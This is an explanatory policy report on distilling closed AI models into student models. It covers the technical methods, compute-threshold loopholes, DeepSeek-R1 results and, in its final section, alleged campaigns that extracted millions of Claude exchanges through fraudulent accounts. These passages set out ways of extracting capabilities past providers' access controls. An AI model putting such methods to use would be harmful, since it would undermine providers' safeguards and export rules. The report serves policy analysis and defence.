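# Distillation from closed AI models and the rules on access to model weights

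## How distillation works and what the two kinds of rule control

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers have used the technique for more than a decade, mostly to turn their own large models into small ones that run faster and cost less. It also works on somebody else's model. A company that keeps a model on its own servers still sells the model's answers, and a buyer can train a student on them.

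Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever has them can run the model on their own machines and alter it without asking the developer. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as most of the Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights and sells hosted access, which lets customers type into an app or send requests through a programming interface (API) and get text back.

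Governments that want to control the spread of powerful models have mostly written rules about access to them or the computation used to train them. A distilled student can fall outside both kinds of rule. The cases in the later sections concern whether the law should treat the student's maker like someone who had obtained the teacher's weights.

### What a language model puts out

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Software then picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next one.

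A model computes a full list of probabilities for each token of its answer. These lists hold far more information than the text, but customers of closed models usually don't receive them. Many recent models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before the final answer, and providers of closed models now mostly hide that too.

### Matching the teacher's probabilities

The oldest form of distillation uses the model's output probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, named the method and credited earlier work by Rich Caruana and his collaborators. They observed that the probabilities a trained model gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier will rarely mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but it is many times more likely to do that than to mistake the BMW for a carrot. These small probabilities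 show how the model generalises, and a label such as "BMW" doesn't include them.

Because these probabilities can be minute, Hinton and colleagues flattened them with a temperature T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of option i. At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T moves probability from the favourite to the others. Suppose a teacher has to continue "The capital of Australia is" and knows only four words:

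| Next word | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 8 | 93.6% | 72.6% |
| Sydney | 5 | 4.7% | 16.2% |
| Melbourne | 4 | 1.7% | 9.8% |
| carrot | 0 | 0.03% | 1.3% |

The student computes its own probabilities qᵢ at the same temperature, and training lowers the loss

L = −T² Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

which is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The factor T² is bookkeeping. Raising the temperature shrinks the corrections by about 1/T², and developers often add a second loss on the known correct answers, so the factor keeps the balance between the two steady.

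Training shifts each word's score in proportion to the gap between q and p. If an untrained student gives each of the four words 25%, training it only on the right answer, "Canberra", lowers the scores of the three wrong words by the same amount, 0.25. Training it on the teacher's probabilities at T = 2 lowers Sydney's score by 0.09, Melbourne's by 0.15 and carrot's by 0.24, so the student has begun to rank the wrong answers after one example.

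Hinton and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The same small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. After one correction for its general bias against answering "3", the small network still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the large network's probabilities on other digits.

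For a language model, the developer applies the same loss at every token. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) did this in a large set of controlled experiments and got the best students at T = 1, so the raised temperature is optional. According to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), this form of distillation requires the teacher's full probability list at each step, and a teacher and student that split text into the same tokens. The strongest closed models usually meet neither requirement, so in practice developers use this method to distil their own models or open-weight ones.

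### Training on the teacher's text

The second form needs only the teacher's answers. Kim and Rush (2016) developed it for machine translation in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*. They wanted the student to imitate the teacher's whole sentences, but there are far too many possible sentences to sum over. So they had the teacher translate the training set, kept one high-scoring translation of each sentence, and trained the student on those as if they were the correct ones. In a German–English test, one such translation carried on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Yet their best student ran ten times faster than its teacher with little loss in quality.

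With a chatbot as teacher the procedure has the same three steps. The distiller collects prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, then trains the student on the pairs with the standard next-token loss

L = −Σᵢ log q(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. The loss is large wherever the student found the teacher's next token unlikely. It covers only the answer, since nobody needs the student to learn to write the prompts. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to distil a closed model. Researchers call the setting "black-box": Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, define it as learning from a proprietary teacher's text alone, without its internal scores or parameters.

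Sampled text gives a distiller less information than the teacher's probabilities. Still, *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the American AI company Thinking Machines, notes that sampled answers give an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. If a distiller asks the four-word teacher the Australian question 1,000 times at T = 1, it will write "Canberra" about 936 times, "Sydney" 47 times and "Melbourne" 17 times. "Carrot" will appear about once in 3,000 tries. A provider that withholds the probabilities therefore makes its model slower to learn from, but a distiller can make up some of the difference with enough queries.

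More queries to the teacher do not solve every problem. The teacher's text mixes its decisions with its writing style, and *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* finds that having to learn the style as well greatly hurts a small student's performance. The student's examples also come only from situations the teacher reaches. Thinking Machines compares this to a novice watching a chess grandmaster, who plays very strong moves but in positions the novice will seldom reach. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it has no example of how to continue.

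### Grading the student's own attempts

The third form deals with that problem by letting the student play. The student answers a prompt, and the teacher goes over the answer token by token. In the version that Thinking Machines describes, each token receives the score

log p(token) − log q(token)

where p is the probability the teacher would have given that token at that point and q is the student's own. A token that the student liked and the teacher would hardly ever have written gets a strongly negative score, and training makes it rarer. In one example the student, a small Qwen model, met a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan and treated it as pure arithmetic. The larger Qwen model that served as teacher gave the worst marks to the tokens that opened the wrong line of thought. The false final answer went unpunished, because it followed predictably from everything before it.

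This feedback carries much more information than a single mark for right or wrong. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, who used it to raise a model to 74.4% on a competition-maths test (AIME 2024) with 1,800 hours of GPU time. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only the outcome, took 17,920 hours and reached 67.6%.

Token-by-token grading requires a provider to return the teacher's probabilities for text the teacher did not write, which is an unusual requirement. The least demanding version, which *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls the most common so far, needs only one number per token, but an interface that returns only text does not provide that number.

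There is a way round, however. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, replaced the probabilities with a marking scheme. They used GPT-5.2 through its API as the teacher and a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters as the student. For each prompt:

1. The teacher writes four answers and the student writes eight.
2. The teacher compares the two sets and draws up between four and twelve criteria, each with a weight, aimed at what the student's answers lack.
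3. The teacher checks each student answer against each criterion, yes or no, without knowing who wrote it.
4. The weighted share of criteria passed becomes the answer's reward, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely.

On one number-theory problem, the scheme gave a partly correct attempt 17 of 22 points and a fluent fabrication 5. To measure the effect of not having the teacher's probabilities, Hong and colleagues repeated the experiment with an open-weight teacher, which allowed both methods. Across four maths benchmarks, the student's average score rose from 15.6% to 32.8% with the teacher's probabilities, and to 45.9% with the text-only marking scheme. The experiment covered only one small student and one subject where answers are easy to check, but it undermines the assumption that hiding the probabilities confines a distiller to copying answers.

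The meaning of "distillation" has widened accordingly. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, a legal commentary (Sokhansanj, 2026), applies the term to all three forms, including the use of a frontier model as judge or verifier. A law that defines distillation as training on a model's outputs may or may not cover a student model that trains on its own answers and uses the teacher only to grade them.

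### Counting the compute

Several of the rules in later sections depend on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training a model. Two rules of thumb, both from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, are enough to follow the arguments. Running a model over one token takes about two operations per parameter (a parameter is one of the weights): a multiplication and an addition. Training has to work backwards through the network as well, to find out how each weight should change, and that costs about twice as much again. Hence:

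- training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens
- compute to generate text ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens generated

Both leave out computation that grows with the length of the text the model is processing, and Busbridge and colleagues consider both too rough for small models that handle long texts. For a model that uses only some of its weights on each token, the relevant number is how many it uses per token.

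A hypothetical teacher model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, just above a legal threshold of 10²⁵. A student model with 10 billion parameters, trained on the same amount of ordinary text, takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP. If the teacher then writes a billion tokens for the student to train on, the writing takes 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the extra training takes 6 × 10¹⁹. Together these add less than 0.1% to the student's total, which stays at about 6% of the threshold. Including the compute that trained the teacher raises the total to 1.26 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

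Busbridge and colleagues calculate the compute used in distillation by adding up the compute for training the student, running the teacher and, optionally, training the teacher. In their experiments, distillation beat ordinary training only up to a certain compute budget, and only when the teacher already existed or had other uses. Ordinary training gave the better model when a teacher had to be trained to make a single student, so a distiller saves compute by using a teacher that someone else has already trained. The experiments covered students that learn from probabilities during basic training, with models of up to 12.6 billion parameters. The numbers therefore do not carry over directly to chatbots, but the overall pattern probably does.

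### Three kinds of rule

An access-based rule depends on who receives which kind of access to a model. Such rules usually cover the weights because, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* notes, an adversary who has them can run the model without restrictions, modify it for harmful purposes, or study it to build a competitor. They can also cover hosted access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports a recent case in which, according to legal commentators, the United States for the first time enforced export controls on the use of a running model instead of on chips or weights.

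A compute-based rule applies to models trained with more than a set amount of compute, for example 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators were worried about what models could do, and they used training compute as a proxy for capability. Kaplan and colleagues had found that language models improve smoothly and predictably with compute over many orders of magnitude, so a very large training run was a fair sign of a very capable model. Compute is also measurable, as *The LLM Mirage* (2026) points out in a critical account of how American policy came to rely on it. Supporters presented the threshold only as a first filter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it the best tool then available for picking out models that deserve scrutiny, and "one tool among many".

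The Biden administration's January 2025 Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion combined the two kinds of rule. It restricted access to weights and mostly used training compute to determine which models' weights it covered.

A conduct-based rule depends on how someone obtained access, regardless of what they built with it. The rationale is that ordinary distillation is common and often useful, while people who collect outputs on a vast scale under false identities are likely to be those a provider or government would have refused access. Advocates disagree about which conduct the rule should cover. *AI Distillation Attacks*, from the policy institute IAPS, defines an attack by the intent to extract capabilities in violation of the provider's terms of service. Sokhansanj thinks a breach of terms is too weak a basis and would target fraudulent accounts and the evasion of access controls.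 A customer who pays under their own name and secretly trains a rival model on the answers is an attacker under IAPS's definition but, in Sokhansanj's view, mainly in breach of contract.

### The gap that distillation opens

The arithmetic above shows why distillation is a problem for compute-based rules. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes how a developer could exploit this deliberately by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, distilling it into a student below the threshold and selling the student. How well this works depends on whether the authorities check compute reports and look for unreleased models. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* argues more generally that existing measures of compute do not account for distillation at all, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that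 comparable models may stay below the thresholds.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) proposes counting all the compute that a developer uses upstream of the final system, and identifies distillation as the main loophole to close. This would cover the hidden teacher, because the same developer paid for both models. It would do much less about a student distilled from a competitor's closed model, because the student's developer only bought the teacher's answers and spent nothing on training it. To bring such a student over the threshold, a rule would have to count compute that another company used, and that company may not have published the amount.

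Access-based rules have different gaps. A rule that protects only weights doesn't cover distillation, because the student's maker never accesses the teacher's weights. Those stay on the provider's servers, and the student has its own weights, with different values and often a different architecture. A rule that also covers hosted access can stop the collection of new answers, but the answers already collected are ordinary text files. Researchers often publish such collections for others to train on, as Thinking Machines mentions in passing, and anyone who downloads one needs no account with the provider. A conduct-based rule also misses this last case unless it applies to everyone who later receives the data.

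This doesn't establish how much a student model gains from its teacher's answers, or whether the student is as dangerous as a stolen copy of the teacher's weights. The gap in the rules matters little if the gain is small. The best public evidence on the size of the gain comes from a developer that distilled its own model and published the scores.

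## How much capability passes through outputs: DeepSeek-R1 and its distilled models

In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, trained small models on ChatGPT's answers and found that the models picked up its style but very little of its ability. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released smaller models trained on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1, and the best of them scored within eight points of R1 on competition mathematics. This section starts with the earlier study because it explains part of the later result.

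### The 2023 imitation study

By early 2023, several groups had trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and said the models nearly matched it. Vicuna's developers claimed it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They started from GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, with 7 and 13 billion. Their main training set consisted of ChatGPT conversations that people had already posted online, which they gathered without querying OpenAI: about 50,000 dialogues from a sharing website, 27,000 answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges from public chat channels. The largest version of the set had 150 million tokens.

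About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They judged roughly 70% of the best student's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on standard tests of exam questions (MMLU), factual questions (Natural Questions) and short programming tasks (HumanEval), the students did no better than the models they had started from, and sometimes worse. Scores improved when the students started from a larger base model, but not when they were trained on more of ChatGPT's answers.

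The raters had mostly been responding to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens of imitation data. The second figure was about as high as the rate at which ChatGPT gave a list again on a second try. When asked how a family of learning algorithms improves on an older method, ChatGPT gave a mostly correct list of differences, while the student gave a similarly structured list in the same confident tone that was completely wrong. The students also learned to avoid toxic language as ChatGPT does, so they picked up some of its safety behaviour along with its style.

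In a smaller experiment in the same study, Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of the Natural Questions test and trained models on those alone. The 13-billion-parameter model's score on that test rose from 20 to 27, compared with ChatGPT's 31. Training on the much larger collection of general conversations had lowered the same model's score to 15. The researchers could therefore copy one skill but not ChatGPT's full range of abilities, at least with the amounts of data they tried. They concluded that a model gets most of its capability from pre-training, the long first phase of training on ordinary text, and that a modest amount of later training mainly teaches it to draw on what it already knows. They acknowledged that better ways of collecting data or using the teacher model might change the result.

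### R1 and its six students

R1 is an open-weight reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses 37 billion on each token. DeepSeek made it from a base model, V3, largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempted maths and programming problems, software checked the final answers, and training made attempts like the successful ones more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes this process and the distillation that followed.

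To build the students' training set, DeepSeek collected problems whose answers it could check. It had a partly trained version of R1 write several solutions to each, kept only those that reached the correct answer, and threw out traces that were hard to read or mixed languages. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, many of them reused from V3's training. The final set held 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens in total. Maths made up 49% of the examples and code 26%.

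DeepSeek then trained six open-weight models on this text, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama family. It trained each model on the data two or three times with ordinary next-token training. It did not use reinforcement learning afterwards, although it expected this would have improved the models substantially.

The table compares the distilled models with their teacher and with GPT-4o, a leading closed model from 2024 that did not use long reasoning traces. It also includes a control, a 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher. AIME is an American high-school competition whose 2024 edition had 30 problems, MATH-500 is a larger and easier set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 doctoral-level science questions. The last two columns are programming tests. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess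 rating.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Llama 70B student | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Qwen 32B student | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Qwen 14B student | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Llama 8B student | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 7B student | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
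| Qwen 1.5B student | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 | not reported |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |

Even the smallest student beat GPT-4o on both maths tests, though it did much worse on science. The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and trails it by 7 points on AIME and 9 on GPQA. (It isn't twenty times cheaper to run, because R1 leaves most of its parameters idle on any given token.)

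Comparing the students with the finished R1 probably understates how much they learned. The order of the training stages implies that their reasoning examples came from an intermediate version, which DeepSeek calls Dev2. Dev2 scored 74.0% on AIME and 1687 on Codeforces, about the same as the 32B student, but did clearly better than the student on science questions (70.7%) and LiveCodeBench (63.5%). The students' training examples were also better than Dev2's average output, because they included only solutions that had passed the check.

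### The control without a teacher

These scores don't show how much the teacher added, because a capable base model might have reached them through reinforcement learning without a teacher. In a test reported in *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with reinforcement learning on maths, code and science problems for more than 10,000 steps. At each step the model generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of over five million answers, more than six times the number of examples in the distillation set.

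The result was 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for the distilled model. When each model answered every problem 64 times and only its most common answer was scored, the results were 60.0% and 83.3%. The distilled model also led by 7 points on GPQA and 17 on LiveCodeBench. The gap on MATH-500 was under 3 points because both models scored near the maximum.

This is the strongest evidence in the paper, since the two models began from the same weights, but it is only one comparison with one training recipe. The control went straight to reinforcement learning, without the worked examples that DeepSeek gave R1 at the start, and a better recipe might have narrowed the gap. Still, the control was a fair baseline. It performed about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, the Qwen team's reasoning model of the same size, which scored 50.0% on AIME. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on smaller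 models produced no meaningful improvement on AIME, because the answers only grew longer and more repetitive. A later attempt with a 7-billion-parameter maths model reached 22.3%. The distilled Qwen 7B reached 55.5%, though it started from a newer base model.

DeepSeek concluded that distillation was the cheaper and better way to make a small model reason well, but that going beyond the best existing models might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. Only the first conclusion is an immediate concern for a company that is behind.

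DeepSeek distilled the six students from its own model, R1, so it could generate as many answers as it liked and read every trace. R1 itself has been alleged to draw on American models, and DeepSeek acknowledges that V3's web data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. But DeepSeek trained the students on text alone, without using R1's weights or token probabilities, so anyone who could buy the same text could have done the same training.

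### A thousand traces from a closed model

Researchers at Stanford and other American institutions did buy such text at about the same time, on a tiny scale. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the teacher. The model was closed, but at the time its API returned the reasoning trace along with the answer.

They sent Gemini 59,029 questions, then removed faulty examples and every question that either of two Qwen models could solve. They chose 1,000 of the remaining 24,496 from across 50 subject areas, favouring long traces as a sign of difficulty. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which had already been tuned to follow instructions, took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips. This would cost about $14 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for comparable chips.

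The student model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, or from 8 problems to 15 out of 30. A technique applied at run time raised it to 56.7%, or 17 problems. Whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, software blocked the stop and appended the word "Wait", which often made the model recheck its work. Gemini itself scored 60.0%, or 18 problems. On GPQA, the student model's score rose from 49.0% to 56.6%, and to 59.6% with the technique.

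Chance can considerably affect the score on a single test of 30 problems, but the data experiments in the same paper are still informative. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random, the student got 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than the 1,000 chosen examples gave in the same setting, but took 394 chip-hours instead of 7. They needed the large collection to choose those examples from, so the final training set can contain far fewer answers than a distiller has requested. They also compared their student with other groups' models. A Qwen model trained on 17,000 examples distilled from R1 reached 63.3%, between s1 and DeepSeek's own student, which was trained on 800,000. The teachers differed, so these results don't form a single curve, but most of the improvement evidently comes with relatively few examples.

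### Why the students of 2025 did better

A ChatGPT answer from 2023 gave a conclusion and perhaps a short explanation. R1's traces run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and corrections. A student model trained on them learns a way of working that it can apply to new problems. The Berkeley student models were trained mostly on finished answers, and facts memorised from those help little with questions about other facts.

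*The Distillation Game* (2026) tested the effect of traces separately from that of answers, using a Llama model with 3 billion parameters as the student. After training on questions and final answers alone, the student scored 3.4% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash, it scored between 52% and 55%. Part of that gain may come simply from learning to write out its working, which perhaps any teacher could have taught it. On MATH, which is harder, traces raised the score only from 11.3% to between 12.1% and 16.3%, depending on the teacher, so traces from a strong model evidently can't make up for everything a small student lacks.

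Checking the answers probably mattered less. DeepSeek discarded every wrong solution to its reasoning problems, but Muennighoff and colleagues kept theirs, and their student model improved even though their grader found only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct. The student seems to have learned how to approach problems even from failed attempts, so a distiller can use questions with no known answer.

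The base models had also improved. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek's two smallest students started from versions specialised in maths. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that their student's training text already contained a great deal of reasoning, and that the 1,000 traces merely activated what the model had learned from it. Gudibande and colleagues had said much the same about fine-tuning in general, and had predicted that imitation would work better from a stronger base.

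The tests also changed. DeepSeek devoted three quarters of its examples to maths and code, then reported results mainly on those subjects. This is closer to the narrow experiment of 2023 that succeeded than to the broad one that failed. The narrow skill was much more valuable in 2025, because working through a hard problem step by step is useful in many fields.

If the base model already had some of the ability, less of the gain came from the teacher. The control allows a rough estimate of how much. On AIME, Qwen's own instruction-tuned 32B model scored 26.7%, while the base model scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning without a teacher and 72.6% after distillation. So a developer working alone could have gained about 20 of the 46 points, and about 26 came from having R1's text. Another training recipe would give a different split, and Muennighoff and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned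 model under slightly different conditions, but the teacher's share is clearly substantial.

### Where the transfer weakens

DeepSeek's 32B distilled model closed 86% of the gap between Qwen's instruction-tuned model and R1 on AIME, but only 58% on GPQA. GPQA's science questions require more stored knowledge than AIME's math problems, and a smaller model has less room for it.

The distilled models' advantage in competition maths and code does not always carry over to other formal tasks. *Worst-Case Symbolic Constraints Analysis and Generalisation with Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on writing formal constraints for a type of solver program. Every Qwen model distilled from R1 did worse than Qwen's own instruction-tuned model of the same size. At 32 billion parameters, the distilled model scored 50.8% and the instruction-tuned model 69.9%. The paper attributes the gap to R1 having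 no particular skill in this task to pass on, so that the distilled models learned to imitate superficial features of its work. Another possible explanation is that DeepSeek started from the Qwen base model, before Alibaba's instruction tuning, so the distilled models may never have had the skill they appear to have lost.

A better teacher doesn't always help either. Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula to their experiments on distillation during pre-training:

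L_S = L_T + g · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

L_S and L_T are the student's and the teacher's losses, which measure how badly each predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. N is the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. The remaining letters in the bracket are constants that the researchers fitted to their data. As the student gets larger and sees more text, the bracket shrinks and the student approaches its teacher. The factor g is

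g = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ L̃_S))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁f₁)

where L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training, and c₀, c₁, d₁ and f₁ are more fitted constants, all positive. What matters is that g grows as the teacher improves. A stronger teacher therefore lowers the first term of the student's loss and raises the second, since its behaviour is harder to copy. Past some point the second effect wins and the student gets worse. Researchers call this the capacity gap. The teacher's size plays no separate part in the formula, which depends only on how good the teacher is compared with what the student can learn.

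Distillation beats ordinary training only up to a certain compute budget, which also depends on the student and is higher for larger students. Something like the capacity gap also appears with reasoning traces. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long traces. A distiller with a small student may therefore do best with a mid-range teacher, which its provider has less reason to guard.

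### Longer tasks with tools

Most commercial interest has since moved from exam-style questions to agents, which are models that work through long tasks by using tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and reacting to the results. Agents are harder to copy because mistakes that the teacher's examples don't cover build up over a long task.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model trained on 2,322 filtered records of a stronger model using websites. The student beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic copies of websites, and its skill carried over to business software that wasn't in its training data. Both of those models date from 2024, so the student had caught up with an earlier generation of closed models, not the current one.

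Distillation has worked less well for coding. In *SWE-OPD* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on a larger Qwen model's runs on 5,000 programming tasks, and its scores fell by 1.4% to 3.1% across all three benchmarks. The training data included runs in which the larger model failed, and the researchers expect that removing them would have recovered part of the loss. Having the larger model score the smaller one's own attempts worked better for the Qwen models, but closed models rarely provide such scores.

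*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines what such a student copies, using a 32-billion-parameter coding agent trained on runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model. The student used all the kinds of action that Claude used. Its successful runs shared 20.4% of Claude's characteristic tool patterns, and its failed runs shared 19.3%. The researchers suggest that closer imitation could raise the success rate, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak evidence for that. The result looks more like the 2023 finding, where the student acquired the teacher's manner whether or not it got the answer right.

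The evidence on stronger teachers is mixed. In *ActionOPD* (2026), which compares the decisions of teacher and student instead of their exact words, Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters gained between 3.3 and 6.9 points on average across four benchmarks that they hadn't trained on. The stronger of two teachers gave better students at both sizes, even though it came from a different model family. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) reports a split. The method draws lessons from a teacher's successful runs and supplies them to the student as memories. The test was AppWorld, where an agent has to complete everyday tasks across simulated apps:

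| Teacher | Teacher's score | 8B student | 4B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 58.9% | not given |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.6% | 57.1% | 38.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 50.0% | 51.8% | 49.4% |

The 8B student did better with better teachers, but the gains were small once the teacher was good. A teacher that scored 41 points higher raised the student's score by only 7 points. The 4B student did best with GPT-5-mini as its teacher. Even the best student result was 32 points below GPT-5.5, whereas someone who stole GPT-5.5's weights would have had the full model.

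However, these students are small, and nobody has published a comparable test with a student near the size of a frontier model. The R1 results suggest that a larger student would keep more of the teacher's capability.

An agent's ability also depends on more than its weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) argues that distillation now transfers knowledge between whole agents, including their instructions and the software around the model. In *D-Skill* (2026), researchers compared a teacher's runs with a student's on the same tasks, wrote the lessons into a single text file and had the student read it before starting work. This method doesn't change the student's weights or add to its training compute, so a law that defines distillation as training wouldn't cover it.

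### The compute that a student adds

For DeepSeek's 32B student, the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token gives an estimate of the compute that training on R1's text added. Assume 800,000 examples of 6,000 tokens each and two passes through the data:

- tokens processed: 800,000 × 6,000 × 2 = 9.6 × 10⁹
- training compute: 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 9.6 × 10⁹ ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The published average of 5,355 tokens gives 1.7 × 10²¹ for two passes and 2.5 × 10²¹ for three, so the assumptions make little difference.

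Pre-training the same model on all 18 trillion tokens would have taken about 6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 18 × 10¹² ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distillation added roughly 0.05% to that. Alibaba had already done the pre-training and published the weights, so DeepSeek had to supply only the added compute. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is about 54,000 times the added compute and 29 times the student's total. Distilling the s1 student took far less compute still, at most about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if the chips ran at full speed for all 7 chip-hours.

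The control used more compute for a worse result. If its five million attempts also averaged 6,000 tokens, generating them and training on them would have taken about 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, over four times as much as the distillation. This comparison leaves out training the teacher. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 took 147,000 chip-hours and cost $294,000, on top of the training of V3. Creating the 800,000 examples accounted for 5,000 of those hours, or $10,000. A customer buying the same 4.3 billion tokens from a closed provider at, say, $10 per million would pay $43,000, and more if they had to discard many of the answers.

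If the teacher's compute were also counted, perhaps only the largest of R1's six students would have exceeded the lower of the usual thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. V3 used 37 billion parameters per token on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and R1's later training could have added around 10²⁴ at most. With the student's own pre-training included, the total for each of the other five is under 8 × 10²⁴.

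## The campaigns against Claude and other US models, 2024 to 2026

The s1 researchers sent about 59,000 questions to a closed Google model and published what they did with the answers. American AI companies say Chinese competitors have secretly collected millions of answers from closed models and trained on them, which the providers' terms forbid. Most public evidence for these distillation campaigns comes from the companies making the accusations. It gives a rough idea of how many answers the Chinese developers collected, but a much less clear idea of what they gained from them.

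### The companies' accounts

OpenAI complained first. Soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began to investigate whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without permission. In a memo sent to the House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American capabilities and of using American models' outputs to train R1's successor (Bloomberg, in the Taipei Times, 2026). It based these accusations on activity it had seen on its own platform and on an internal review that linked accounts to DeepSeek employees. Bloomberg's article gives no figures for how many answers DeepSeek collected.

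Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave figures for campaigns by DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. The three companies together had over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the campaigns broke its regional restrictions as well as its terms of service.

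| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic | Basis for naming the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers against a marking scheme, replies to political questions that would pass Chinese censorship | request data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision | request data that matched senior employees' public profiles |
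| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding by agents, tool use and coordination of tools | request data and infrastructure, with timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic released a new version of Claude while it was still watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. In a later phase of its own campaign, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek's grading requests resemble the marking scheme that Hong and colleagues tested.

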